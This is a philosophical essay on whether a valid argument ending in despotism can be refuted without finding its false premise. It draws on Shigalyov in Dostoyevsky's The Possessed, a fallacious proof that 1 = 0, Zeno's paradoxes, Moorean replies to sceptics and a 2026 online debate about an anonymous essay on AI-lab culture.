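# Can a valid argument that ends in despotism be refuted without finding its false premise?

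## Valid arguments, hidden premises and Shigalyov's system

Political thinkers have more than once argued that despotism is necessary, starting from premises that most people would grant, such as that people need security or that a common danger calls for common action. Despotism here means rule by a person or small group whose power has no effective check and whom the ruled cannot leave or remove. Each step of such an argument seems to follow from the one before, yet many people are surer that the conclusion is wrong than they are of any objection to a particular step. May a critic reject the argument because of its conclusion, or must the critic first say which premise is false?

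### Shigalyov's ten evenings

In Fyodor Dostoyevsky's novel *The Possessed*, a theorist named Shigalyov has this trouble with his own work. The novel appeared in Russian in the early 1870s. Constance Garnett's 1916 translation spells his name Shigalov, and later translators call the book *Demons*. Shigalyov belongs to a small revolutionary cell in a provincial town, and he presents his system to about fifteen guests at a meeting disguised as a name-day party. The scene fills most of the chapter *A Meeting* in the Standard Ebooks edition.

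Shigalyov says that everyone who designed a society before him, including Plato, Rousseau and the French socialist Fourier, was a dreamer who understood nothing of natural science or of human beings. He says his own system is unfinished and would take ten evenings to explain, one for each chapter. He admits that his data perplex him and that his conclusion contradicts the idea he began with: "Starting from unlimited freedom, I arrive at unlimited despotism." But he adds that the social problem has no other solution.

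A lame schoolteacher who has read Shigalyov's manuscript summarizes the system. One-tenth of mankind is to have absolute liberty and unbounded power over the other nine-tenths. The majority will give up their individuality, become a kind of herd, and recover a primeval innocence through submission and generations of re-education, though they will still have to work. Shigalyov accepts the summary and calls the result the only possible earthly paradise.

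The guests mostly laugh. An officer asks what anyone else could do with a system its own author could not make consistent. Shigalyov agrees that he is in despair, and repeats that there is no other way out. Some guests wonder whether he is mad, and others debate whether his despair is a private matter and propose a vote on it. Shigalyov's sister, the hostess, is uneasy that the schoolteacher can take seriously a man who enslaves nine-tenths of humanity because he does not know what to do with them. A student calls it contemptible to obey aristocrats as if they were gods. Lyamshin, whom the others treat as a buffoon, says he would rather blow up the nine-tenths and leave a handful of educated people to live happily on scientific principles. Shigalyov takes the joke seriously and replies that this might well be the best solution, but that it is hardly practicable.

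Pyotr Verhovensky, the conspirator who organised the cell, cuts his nails throughout and remarks that all such theories are like novels, of which one could write a hundred thousand. The schoolteacher defends the book, but a few minutes later even he calls Shigalyov's theories impracticable. Verhovensky then asks the company to choose between slow talk and quick action, and the ten evenings never take place. During the scene, the guests attack the system's consistency, cruelty and usefulness, and its author's state of mind, but nobody names a false premise or asks how freedom led to despotism.

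The reader does not learn it later either. That same night in Dostoyevsky's novel, Verhovensky describes the manuscript to Stavrogin, the aristocrat he wants as a figurehead. He says that every member of society spies on the others and must inform on them, the general level of education falls, and all are equal in their slavery. He does give a little reasoning. People of great intellect, he says, have always seized power and become despots, and they have done more harm than good, so society must banish or kill them. But this argument starts from equality and the harm that despots do, whereas Shigalyov said that he started from freedom. It also ends with "directors" whom the slaves must obey absolutely, although society was supposed to remove the great intellects to get rid of despots. Stavrogin sees the gap and asks whether Verhovensky exempts himself, and Verhovensky answers that he exempts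 Stavrogin too.

This speech is not a reliable guide to Shigalyov's argument. Verhovensky is feverish, and he declares himself for the system and minutes later damns it. Shigalyov also thinks Verhovensky has misread him. In *A Busy Night*, from the same Standard Ebooks edition, Verhovensky calls Shigalyov "Mr. Fourier", and Shigalyov replies that anyone who confuses him with Fourier knows nothing of the manuscript, even after having had it in his hands. The exchange takes place before the murder of Shatov, a former associate whom Verhovensky accuses of planning to inform. Shigalyov walks away from the killing because it contradicts his programme, but he declines to warn Shatov and predicts that the others will still come to his system sooner or later.

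Dostoyevsky gives a starting point, a result, some measures and two second-hand summaries, but no derivation, so a reader cannot judge whether one exists. The schoolteacher uses the words "highly logical", but he is describing the measures for turning people into a herd. In the Standard Ebooks text, the narrator introduces him as malicious and strikingly vain, with a mocking smile that makes it hard to tell when he is serious.

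### What it takes to refute an argument

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. For example, this argument is valid: whoever keeps order may rule without limit; the general keeps order; therefore the general may rule without limit. Someone who thinks the first premise absurd should still call the argument valid, because validity concerns only the connection between premises and conclusion. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

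Critics refute an argument when they show that it fails to establish its conclusion. They diagnose it when they identify the faulty premise or step and explain why it seemed right. A successful diagnosis is always a refutation, but these definitions leave open whether a critic can refute an argument without diagnosing it.

Suppose a valid argument has a false conclusion. If all its premises were true, its conclusion would have to be true as well. So at least one premise must be false, but this reasoning doesn't show which one.

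Applying this to Shigalyov gives a result that the officer at the party came close to. Shigalyov reports that his conclusion contradicts the idea he started from. If that idea is one of his premises and his derivation is valid, his premises cannot all be true, because together they imply both the idea and its negation. So either the derivation is invalid or at least one premise is false, and in neither case has he established despotism. A listener could know this on the first evening, without hearing any of the chapters or making a moral judgement about slavery.

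Shigalyov might reply that he gives up the freedom premise and keeps the rest. If his premises together lead to something incompatible with unlimited freedom, then the remaining premises alone show that unlimited freedom is untenable. But they need not show that unlimited despotism is right, because he derived despotism partly from the premise he has dropped. Every arrangement between the two extremes is therefore open again.

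Shigalyov has a better reply: freedom was his aim, not one of his premises. A man who sets out to secure unlimited freedom for everyone and finds that human nature allows it only to a tenth of people has been disappointed, but he has not contradicted himself. On this reading, a critic does need the notebook, or some other ground for rejecting what is in it. Dostoyevsky's text does not settle which reading is right.

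### A proof that 1 = 0

An example from arithmetic is clearer, because everyone agrees that the conclusion is false. The following "proof" starts by assuming that two nonzero numbers are equal. The last column checks each line by substituting 1 for both letters.

| Line | Equation | What is supposed to permit it | With a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | Assumption (a and b are not zero) | 1 = 1 |
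| 2 | a² = ab | Multiply both sides by a | 1 = 1 |
| 3 | a² − b² = ab − b² | Subtract b² from both sides | 0 = 0 |
| 4 | (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) | Factorise both sides | 0 × 2 = 1 × 0 |
| 5 | a + b = b | Divide both sides by a − b | 2 = 1 |
| 6 | a = 0 | Subtract b from both sides | 1 = 0 |
| 7 | 1 = 0 | Divide both sides by a | 1 = 0 |

Lines 1 to 4 are true and line 5 is false, so the fault lies in the division. Anyone who knows that two products with a common factor are equal may cancel that factor only if it is not zero. Zero times 2 equals zero times 1, and 2 does not equal 1. The step to line 5 therefore depends on the premise that a − b is not zero, and the proof nowhere states it. (Line 7 also divides, but there the first line has at least supplied the condition that a is not zero.)

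Line 5 does not follow without the missing premise, "a − b is not zero". Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but the argument still cannot be sound because the premise contradicts "a = b".

Someone who can count but has forgotten all algebra cannot find the bad line in the proof, but knows there is one because 1 is not 0. This person has refuted the proof without diagnosing its error, and nobody would call that unreasonable or ask them to believe that 1 = 0 until the error is found. A mathematician who finds the error in line 5 also learns that the other steps are valid and that any proof that cancels an unknown factor is worth checking carefully.

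### Unstated premises and buried ones

A "hidden" premise may be unstated or buried. An unstated premise is a claim that the argument needs in order to be valid but that nobody has stated. A buried premise is one that someone has stated, but so deep in the reasoning that readers pass over it. The difference affects what a critic is entitled to say.

Suppose someone argues only that the general keeps order and therefore may rule without limit. The argument is not yet valid, because it lacks a premise linking keeping order to unlimited rule. A critic can fairly deny that the conclusion follows, and has no duty to supply the missing premise. The proponent must supply it, and once the proponent states that whoever keeps order may rule without limit, everyone can see what the argument assumed.

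The proponent could also supply the safer premise that if the general keeps order, then the general may rule without limit. Adding a premise that merely links the existing premises to the conclusion will make any argument valid, but it will not persuade anyone who did not already accept the conclusion. Validity is therefore easy to achieve, and praise for an argument's rigour should count for little until its premises have been stated.

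Burial is harder to deal with. In a ten-chapter treatise, for example, the author might define a "lawful ruler" in the second chapter as anyone who keeps order, then state in the seventh, as a settled principle, that nobody may resist a lawful ruler or limit his powers. By the tenth chapter the general's unlimited rule does follow, and a critic who denies this is mistaken. The author introduced the doubtful claim by redefining a familiar term, and a reader who accepted the definition can search the last chapter for a bad step without finding one. A premise is easier to bury in a longer exposition, so Shigalyov's ten evenings are significant as well as funny.

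So when an argument has an unstated premise, the critic has an easy answer and does not need to appeal to the badness of the conclusion. The hard cases are valid arguments that state every premise, where the critic cannot find the false one.

### The exchange of 2026

Early in 2026 an anonymous essay called *The Possessed Machines* used Shigalyov to criticise the culture of AI companies and of people who work on the risks of AI. Its author claims to be a former employee of an AI laboratory, but readers on the forum LessWrong raised doubts in a thread titled *The Possessed Machines summary*. According to a note on the essay's site, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the text sentence for sentence to conceal the author's style, but the note appeared only after some readers had remarked that the prose sounded machine-made. One reader thought that gaps in the chapter numbers, such as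 a jump from 18 to 21, might be a sign of cuts to protect the author's identity. Two commenters found that the author's picture of the laboratories did not match what they knew, and one thought it plausible that the writer had relied only on public writings. These doubts weaken the essay as testimony about what happens inside companies, but anyone can assess its claims about method without knowing who made them.

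The anonymous author takes two positions on method that are hard to reconcile, in passages that appear in *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"*, a critical reply on LessWrong. In the first, the author writes that nobody can quite refute Shigalyov, because his conclusions do follow from his premises; the error is in the premises, which are hidden by a mass of reasoning. In the vocabulary above, the author is describing a valid argument with a hidden false premise. This reading goes beyond Dostoyevsky's text, where the guests fail to refute the derivation because they never hear it and the reasoning stays in the notebook.

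The author takes the second position when discussing the "pivotal act", a proposal to use one trusted AI system to prevent all other AI development. The author grants that the reasoning is internally consistent and calls the conclusion monstrous, but identifies no false premise. In practice, this treats a monstrous conclusion as enough to show that an argument is wrong, even when nobody can find the error.

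The LessWrong critic objected that the essay does not follow its own method for defeating a system like Shigalyov's, which is to find the hidden premises and argue against them. The critic reconstructs the essay's reasoning as follows: the argument begins with freedom and ends with despotism, so it is Shigalyovian, so it is valid but unsound, so its conclusion is wrong. The problem is the step from "Shigalyovian" to "unsound". If "Shigalyovian" only describes where an argument starts and ends, it does not follow that any premise is false. If the word also means that a premise is false, someone has to show that before applying it. The critic writes that calling the conclusion monstrous is "not a real argument," but also admits to not knowing what the hidden premises are.

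A commenter on *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* disagreed and pointed to the proof that 1 = 0. People who see that proof conclude that some premise or step is false, even if they cannot find it. In the political case, the commenter said, the contradiction is moral rather than logical, and the objector cannot stand the world presented as necessary in the argument. The commenter thought the right response was to work with the objector to find the error.

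The commenter is right that if the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher, argued similarly against sceptics. But the analogy with arithmetic doesn't establish that the conclusion is false in this case. Everybody knows that 1 is not 0, whereas the proponent of the argument denies that despotism is wrong in every circumstance, including when the alternative is extinction. Someone who says they "cannot stand" a certain world is stating a fact about themselves, and that world could still be the least bad one available. Both sides want the faulty premise found, but they disagree about whether a moral conviction can ever be firm enough to make it reasonable to reject the argument before then.

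The essay's author also suggests that some of those who discuss human extinction calmly are numb rather than wise. The critic replied that this is a reason to distrust the speakers but does not weaken their arguments. The critic rejected the author's description of these people but thought the underlying worry deserved a hearing, because self-serving motives bias reasoning. On a subject this complicated, the critic thought, nobody should trust an argument merely because it seems sound, whether or not its conclusion is monstrous.

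Critics of an argument for despotism can therefore respond in several ways. They can deny that the conclusion follows and leave the proponent to state whatever premise is missing. They can identify the false premise and explain why it looked true. If they cannot find it, they can still infer that some premise is false because the conclusion is, which is rejection by the conclusion. They can construct a parallel argument with the same form and a plainly false conclusion, to show that the form is invalid or a shared premise is false. They can withhold assent because the argument is long and any step might be wrong. They can accept the conclusion and revise the moral judgement it contradicts. If a proponent insists, as Shigalyov does, that there is no alternative, they can also look for one.

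## The case that a critic must find the false premise

Philosophy students usually learn that anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to deny one of its premises. Daniel Korman illustrates this rule in *Appendix A — Logic*, in his textbook *Learning from Arguments*, with an argument about a chicken named Camilla: Camilla is cute, it is wrong to eat cute things, and therefore it is wrong to eat Camilla. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that she is cute or that eating cute things is always wrong. Korman warns readers that they will dislike many of the conclusions in his book, and that rejecting any of them "always requires finding some premise to deny."

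The rule is based on consistency, because a person who accepts every premise of a valid argument and denies its conclusion holds beliefs that cannot all be true. Consistency requires a little less than Korman does, since a listener could say "one of these premises is false, but I don't know which" without contradiction. But the proponent can still ask how confident the listener is in each premise.

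Suppose the argument has three premises and the critic is 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 15 per cent, the sum of the three separate chances. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is true if all the premises are, so the critic should be at least 85 per cent sure of it. Conversely, a critic who is 99 per cent sure that the conclusion is false must have doubts about the three premises that add up to at least 99 per cent, and so must give at least one premise a 33 per cent chance or more of being false. Nobody can consistently find each premise of a short argument nearly certain and the conclusion almost certainly false. The critic could still doubt all three premises equally, so the arithmetic doesn't force anyone to name one. But the proponent may fairly ask which premise the critic doubts most, and with only three to choose from, it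 would be odd to have no answer.

Korman also gives an exception to his own rule. At the end of *Appendix A — Logic* he borrows an example from the philosopher Vann McGee. Esmée, Grant and Celeste are finalists in a talent show. Esmée was superb, Grant was good and Celeste was a disaster. The first premise is that a woman is going to win. The second is that if a woman is going to win, then if Esmée loses, Celeste will win. It seems to follow that if Esmée loses, Celeste will win, but that is false, because Grant would win. Korman concludes, against nearly every logician, that the form of this argument is not always valid, and he leaves readers to work out what, if anything, has gone wrong. So a critic may sometimes blame the form instead of a premise. Korman blames the form because the premises look true and the conclusion is plainly false, so he relies on the conclusion more than his rule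 for the rest of the book would suggest.

### Begging the question

A critic who rejects an argument for despotism because of its conclusion makes a valid inference, but one that assumes despotism is not justified. The proponent has just argued that it is justified, so the critic begs the question by taking the disputed point for granted.

The proponent starts from premises that the critic accepts, or at least has not challenged, while the critic starts from a claim that the proponent rejects. If both want to settle the disagreement by reasoning together, only the proponent has offered a starting point that the other side hasn't rejected. A defender of the premise-finding rule would say that the critic should therefore make the next move.

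The charge of begging the question depends on who the opponent is. *Understanding the Strategy of Attacking Premises* (2006) allows a listener to challenge a speaker's reasons by showing that they have consequences the speaker finds unacceptable. By that standard, a critic may use the badness of despotism against a proponent who also thinks despotism is bad and had not noticed where the premises led. Shigalyov despairs of his own result, so a critic could fairly ask him why he doesn't give up a premise. This doesn't work against someone who welcomes the result. The charge also doesn't settle what a critic should privately believe, since a person thinking alone has no opponent to beg the question against.

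### What happens to a premise that nobody challenges

Advocates of attacking premises sometimes overlook that a valid argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion, so a critic who finds the false premise has not shown that despotism is wrong. *Understanding The Strategy Of Attacking Premises* explains what the attack does achieve by looking at how people use arguments in conversation. People tend to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, which the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid called the principle of credulity. People who see that a claim follows from their beliefs ought to believe that claim too. A listener who lets the premises pass therefore counts as having accepted them, and then has to accept the conclusion. Asking "How do you know?" prevents this, because the speaker must then support the premise before using it again.

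The philosopher W. W. Bartley distrusted that question because he thought each answer would invite it again, so nobody could finish defending anything. The same paper replies that real people do not ask questions without end. A questioner can ask once, then agree with the answer or move on to a different kind of criticism.

In the long treatise imagined earlier, the author states in chapter seven that nobody may limit a lawful ruler. If a reader accepts this and objects only in chapter ten, the author can correctly reply that the reader has already agreed. The reader can withdraw his agreement, but he must then say which claim he no longer accepts.

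The principle from chapter seven can also support conclusions other than the one in chapter ten. If nobody may limit a lawful ruler, then courts may not review his arrests, newspapers may not publish his accounts, and the legislature may not refuse him money. A reader who rejects only the final chapter still holds the principle and may apply it to a smaller case, such as secret trials during an emergency, where the result does not look monstrous enough to stop him. Finding the false premise removes its support from all of these conclusions at once. Bartley did this when he criticized the basic assumptions, or "feet", on which whole systems of thought stood. By the account of validity in *Understanding the Strategy*, the statements in those systems only lost that support, so the paper overstates the result when it says Bartley showed them to be false.

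### Hobbes reads Euclid

The best-known story in favour of tracing an argument back to its premises concerns Thomas Hobbes, who later wrote an argument for an absolute sovereign. According to his friend and biographer John Aubrey, Hobbes was forty before he looked at geometry. In a gentleman's library he found Euclid's *Elements* open at the forty-seventh proposition of the first book, read it, and swore that it was impossible. The proof referred him to an earlier proposition, and the proof of that one to another, and he kept reading back until he was convinced. Aubrey writes that this made Hobbes fall in love with geometry. Today in Science History dates the episode to 1629. Aubrey first met Hobbes in 1634, as a schoolboy, so he did not see it happen.

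The proposition is Pythagoras' theorem, that in a right-angled triangle the square on the longest side has the same area as the squares on the other two sides together. Euclid draws a line from the right angle straight across the large square, cutting it into two rectangles, and proves that each rectangle has the same area as one of the smaller squares. His proof uses two earlier results, that two triangles match if two sides and the angle between them are equal, and that a triangle has half the area of a parallelogram on the same base and between the same parallel lines. A reader who doubts either result can turn back to its proof, and so on down to the definitions and postulates at the front of the book.

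Hobbes could have stopped at "this is impossible" and inferred that Euclid had made a mistake somewhere. That inference would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false. He discovered his own error only because he looked for a bad step in the proof and could not find one. Someone who always rejects arguments because of their conclusions cannot discover their errors this way.

However, the story supports the rule better than most political cases would. Hobbes had never studied geometry, so he had little evidence that the theorem was impossible, whereas people who condemn despotism can cite a good deal of experience. Euclid's starting points are also far more secure than any premise about what people will do when nobody restrains them. And the method did not stop Hobbes from later publishing faulty proofs that he had squared the circle. The mathematician John Wallis spent years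 exposing the errors in his geometry. Aubrey regretted that Hobbes had come to the subject too late, and so had "lain so open to his learned mathematical antagonists."

### The standard that philosophers set for paradoxes

Philosophers have considered this problem most carefully in their work on paradoxes, which are arguments where premises that seem true lead, by steps that seem valid, to a conclusion that seems false. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that the fast runner Achilles can never catch a tortoise that has a head start. By the time Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, and when he reaches the new place, it has moved on again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, nobody can answer this argument by chasing a tortoise, because Zeno is right that Achilles must run to every place where the tortoise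 has been. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine agrees that asserting the obvious is not an adequate response.

The modern answer to Zeno's paradox is to add up the times. Suppose Achilles runs at 10 metres per second and the tortoise, which starts 90 metres ahead, moves at 1 metre per second. Achilles takes 9 seconds to reach the tortoise's starting point, then 0.9 seconds to cover the 9 metres it has crawled in the meantime, then 0.09 seconds, and so on. These infinitely many times add up to exactly 10 seconds, and at that moment both are 100 metres from where Achilles started. Zeno wrongly assumed that infinitely many stages cannot be finished in a finite time. The assumption is attractive because every stage takes some time and no stage is the last.

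The philosopher Stephen Schiffer uses the term "happy-face solution" for an answer that identifies the false assumption and explains why it seemed true. *Towards an Unhappy-Face Solution to the Sorites Paradox* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, describes the two parts as identifying the mistake and removing its air of plausibility.

Keith DeRose sets a similar standard for responses to scepticism about knowledge. He discusses this argument: I do not know that I am not a bodiless brain in a vat, fed with false experiences; if I do not know that, then I do not know that I have hands; therefore I do not know that I have hands. McKenna, in *The Disappearance of Ignorance*, quotes DeRose's demand that a solution do more than reject the least certain of the three claims because the other two seem true. It should also explain "how we fell into this skeptical trap in the first place". DeRose's own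 explanation is that "know" requires a higher standard in some conversations than in others. A sceptic who mentions the brain in a vat raises the standard until hardly anything counts as knowledge. In ordinary conversation the standard is lower, and people do know that they have hands. Speakers overlook the change, so the argument seems to threaten their ordinary knowledge.

John Norton, in *Paradoxes*, gives another reason to require critics to find the false premise. He writes that the philosopher's task is to "find exactly where the trick lies". If an argument ends in a contradiction, something in it must be wrong, but if its conclusion only seems absurd, the error may lie in the reader's intuitions. One of Norton's examples is a spaceship that accelerates so sharply that after a finite time it has no position anywhere in space. This breaks the laws of physics as they are now understood,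 but Norton argues that it is unfamiliar, not contradictory. The claim that despotism is justified does not contradict itself either, so a defender of the premise-finding rule can say that nobody knows whether the argument or the reader's reaction needs correcting until somebody examines the premises.

Not everyone accepts the full standard. McKenna notes that the sceptical argument may not be very persuasive. In a study DeRose ran with Joshua Knobe, ordinary adults mostly did not find it persuasive, and DeRose grants that people who are drawn to it feel that way only in some settings. McKenna asks why a solution must explain an appearance that is neither widespread nor lasting. Philosophers have also argued that a person can know something without believing it, and nobody seems obliged to explain why that might look true. But this objection is weaker against arguments for despotism, at least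 those that have won over many people and start from premises that decent people hold, because it is clearly useful to explain the appeal of an argument that keeps persuading people.

Greenough (2018), in *Neutralism and Conceptual Engineering*, relaxes the standard in a different way. At one extreme are Schiffer's "happy-face" solutions, which identify a single faulty premise, and at the other are "unhappy-face" solutions, which show only that the premises are jointly at fault. Greenough thinks both are rare. Between these extremes, a critic might show that two premises cannot both be true without saying which is false, and Greenough thinks this can be specific enough to treat a paradox effectively. If he is right, a critic does not always need to find the one false premise, and narrowing the fault to a pair is already progress.

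### How to find a premise

The most useful method is to try to describe a situation in which the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false. The short argument from earlier was that the general keeps order and therefore may rule without limit. In a country where the general keeps order but a parliament sets his budget and can dismiss him, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The argument must therefore rely on some further claim that rules out such countries. If nobody can describe such a situation, the argument is probably valid, and the critic should turn to its stated premises.

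Another method is to look for a word that changes its meaning during the argument. Zeno also argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at each instant it is at rest. Bowling Green State University's *Zeno's Paradoxes* sets this out as a valid argument in numbered lines, states that one of two premises must be false, and asks students which one and why. The answer depends on what "at rest" means. At a single instant the arrow is at rest in the sense that it does not travel from one point to another, but not in the sense that matters for motion, because its velocity at that instant is not zero. A reader who does not separate the two meanings will find both premises plausible, because each is plausible under one of them.

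When an argument has a gap, the critic or the proponent has to decide what fills it. The weakest filler is the conditional "if the general keeps order, then the general may rule without limit". Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, explains that such a conditional adds nothing, because anyone who offers an argument already claims that if its premises are true then its conclusion is true. In "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal", by contrast, the unstated premise that all men are mortal gives a reason for the inference, and a critic can test it on people other than Elvis.

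Hitchcock (1985) observes in *Enthymematic Arguments* that most arguments outside careful philosophy and mathematics have gaps of this kind. He proposes filling them by finding an expression that occurs more than once and generalising over it. In the argument about the general, "the general" occurs in both the premise and the conclusion, and replacing it with "anyone" produces the claim that anyone who keeps order may rule without limit. If the repeated expression is a longer phrase, he generalises over the whole phrase unless the result would be implausible. The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst reach a similar result from the way people talk. They call the weakest filler the "logical minimum" and prefer a "pragmatic optimum", the more informative claim that speakers commit themselves to by offering that reason for that conclusion.

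Such rules can be unfair when applied without thought. Suppose a prosecutor says that a man confessed and is therefore guilty. The premise that mechanically fills the gap, which *The Case of the Missing Premise* discusses, is that anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty. This is false, because people sometimes confess falsely, but the prosecutor may have meant only that confessions are usually true. As Hitchcock notes, a deductive standard is wrong for some arguments, and this may be one of them. A critic who attacks the universal claim would then be attacking a straw man, since the prosecutor never believed it. *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises* (Macagno and Damele, 2013) connects this fault with the strategic use of unstated premises. The American philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished the assumptions that an argument needs from those that its author actually uses. A critic should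 look for the needed assumptions to judge whether the argument can succeed, but has to ask the author, or read more of his work, to find out what he believes.

Some theorists doubt that arguments really have missing premises. *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes Dan Levi's 1995 proposal that the gaps appear only because analysts insist on setting out everything people say as premises and a conclusion. That may well be true of casual talk, but someone who says that reason compels everyone to accept an unlimited ruler has claimed that a conclusion follows from premises, and can hardly object when asked to state them.

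### From freedom to despotism in six lines

Dostoyevsky never gives Shigalyov's derivation, so the argument below is a reconstruction to show how the methods work. It may differ from the one in the notebook.

1. Society ought to protect everyone's freedom.
2. Society can protect everyone's freedom only if there is a power strong enough to overcome anyone.
3. So there ought to be a power strong enough to overcome anyone.
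4. Nobody can check a power that is strong enough to overcome anyone.
5. So there ought to be a power that nobody can check.
6. So one person or a small group ought to rule without any check, over people who can neither remove them nor leave.

Each inference has a gap, and the way to find it is to imagine a case in which the inference fails.

| Inference | A case in which it fails | The claim that would rule this case out |
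|---|---|---|
| From 1 and 2 to 3 | The new power protects people from one another and then enslaves them all | Such a power will leave people freer than they would be without it |
| From 3 and 4 to 5 | The police can overcome any burglar or gang, but a court can overrule them and a council can dismiss their chief | "Anyone" means the same in line 2 as in line 4 |
| From 5 to 6 | All the citizens hold the power together in an assembly, and any of them may emigrate | Only a person or small group can hold such a power, and nobody can leave its territory |

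The claim in the top row matters most morally. The argument's stated aim is to protect everyone's freedom, but line 2 is only the claim that a very strong power is *necessary* for this. Something necessary for a goal may not be enough to achieve it, and may even defeat it. Once somebody writes down the missing claim that people will be freer under the new power than without it, the proponent has to defend it. Shigalyov would find this hard, because by his own account nine-tenths of mankind end up with no freedom.

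In the middle row, a phrase changes its meaning. "Strong enough to overcome anyone" may mean stronger than any single person or gang. Line 2 is then plausible but line 4 is false, since courts, voters and disobedient officers check police forces that no burglar could defeat. The phrase may instead mean stronger than everybody put together, including the people who work for the power itself. Line 4 is then plausible, but nobody has given a reason to believe line 2, because stopping a gang does not take a force that could defeat the whole country. A critic can therefore say that lines 2 and 4 have not both been justified on any single reading, without calling either one false in itself. This resembles the intermediate treatment that Greenough describes. The change in meaning also explains the argument's appeal, since a reader who takes the lines one at a time will give each the meaning that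 makes it plausible.

This diagnosis applies only to the six lines above. A proponent could reply that they are a straw man and offer a better argument. The critic would then have to start again, but would at least have made the proponent produce that argument.

### Why naming a premise can be cheap

The main objection to the premise-finding rule is that it is too easy to satisfy, because a critic can always deny a premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any paradox can be treated by giving up enough of its crucial assumptions, and the interesting question is which ones to give up and why. Suppose a critic dislikes line 6 and declares line 4 false. If the critic's only reason is that line 4 helps to produce line 6, the critic is still rejecting the argument because of its conclusion and has only chosen which premise to deny. The proponent can again complain that the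 critic is begging the question.

Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise shows that naming a faulty assumption is not enough. Aristotle held that Zeno should not have treated the path as an actual infinity of places, since at any time the runner has divided it into only a finite number of parts. Most scholars accepted this until the late nineteenth century. The present solution grants Zeno the actual infinity but denies that it is too many places to visit in a finite time. Both answers block the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the later one because its concepts come from calculus, which had already proved useful in mathematics and physics, whereas Aristotle's concepts have no such record. For some two thousand years, people who trusted Aristotle's diagnosis correctly believed that Achilles catches the tortoise but, on the present view, misidentified the error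 in Zeno's argument.

So the rule must also require that the critic's reason for doubting the premise not depend on the conclusion being false. The objection to the proof that 1 = 0 meets this condition, because dividing by zero is a mistake whatever the proof concludes. So does the objection to line 4, since someone who had never seen line 6 and had no opinion about despotism could still notice that courts overrule police forces. The reason may come from outside the debate. McKenna thinks a solution to scepticism need not come from reflection on the sceptical argument itself, and a critic of despotism may likewise use history, psychology or economics.

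With this condition added, the rule requires something valuable, but critics will sometimes be unable to provide it. A critic may be confident that despotism is unjustified and have read every line of the argument carefully, yet have no independent reason to doubt one line more than another. If this critic had to name a premise anyway, they would only be guessing.

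## The case that a false conclusion is enough

A critic can be sure that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the weak premise. G. E. Moore's reply to Bertrand Russell is a model for such a critic. Russell's argument implied that Moore did not know for certain that the object in front of him was a pencil or that his listener was conscious. Fuqua (2021) quotes Moore's reply in *Ethical Mooreanism*. Moore counted four assumptions in Russell's reasoning, including that beliefs based on induction or analogy can never be certain knowledge. He said that he was more certain of the pencil than of any one of the four, "let alone all four." He agreed with Russell about the other three, so he was rejecting the one about induction and analogy. But his reply rests on comparing how certain he was of the pencil and of the assumptions, and a critic who cannot pick out a premise to reject can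 make the same kind of comparison.

### Moore's reply to the sceptic

McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, gives the general form of such replies: if the surprising thesis is true, some obvious claim is false; but the obvious claim is true, so the thesis is false. In Moore's most famous example, the thesis was that there is no external world, and the obvious claim was that he had hands, which he held up. This is rejection by the conclusion, and McPherson notes that it "does nothing to locate the problem" in the sceptic's argument.

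In *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, Sampson says that most people already reason like this about Zeno. They cannot say what is wrong with his argument, but they still believe that cars move. Sampson thinks they are right, because one of Zeno's abstract premises is much more likely to be false than it is that nothing moves. The example of people who trusted Aristotle's diagnosis supports Sampson's view, since they were right about the race even if Aristotle had misidentified Zeno's mistake.

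When a reader finds no error in an argument, either there is none or the reader is not clever or well informed enough to see it. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision*, says that the reader should ask which explanation is better. If refusing to accept the conclusion is dogmatism, he writes, it is an unusually modest kind, because it rests on the reader's own limitations. The answer depends on the argument and on who has searched it. Someone who spends an evening on a ten-chapter treatise learns little from finding no mistake in it. If fifty specialists have spent ten years on a four-line argument in plain words and found nothing, a hidden error is a less likely explanation, though Zeno's arguments are about that short and their errors went unfound for much longer.

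Kelly also says that Moore may have been trying to prove to the sceptic that there is an external world, or may have been defending himself by giving reasons to think that the sceptic's argument fails. Kelly thinks the defence has had more influence. Such a defence can refute an argument without identifying its false premise.

Fuqua rejects what he calls "hyper-rationalism", the view that people can keep their ordinary knowledge only if they can say why the sceptic's argument fails. But he thinks a person who hears the argument must at least notice that the ordinary belief is much more plausible than what the sceptic offers, and that someone who never makes this comparison may lose the knowledge. He agrees that somebody should find the error, but treats this as a separate task.

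Kelly suspects that no philosophical argument could ever make it reasonable to become a sceptic, and that people can know this before hearing the argument. Others think this goes too far. Pickavance's *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* (2011) argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. Susanna Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* points out that science has overturned common sense and that scientific arguments depend on philosophical assumptions, so some philosophical assumptions must be more credible than some common sense. Sampson does not claim that rejecting an argument for its conclusion always works, and says the comparisons are always made case by case. This limited claim is enough for a critic of despotism, who has only one argument to answer.

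### Moral convictions as evidence

Moore did not use this method in ethics, but several later philosophers have. Their usual target is error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but there are none. Sampson answers it with the claim that it is wrong to burn someone alive for light to read by. Huemer (2005), in *Ethical Intuitionism*, considers an argument whose two premises are that good and bad, if they existed, would necessarily motivate every rational being, and that nothing can do that. It follows that nothing is good or bad, so a nuclear war would not be bad. Huemer replies that a nuclear war would be bad, so one of the premises is false, but he does not say which. He finds the claim that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain far more obvious than the claim that nothing can motivate every rational being.

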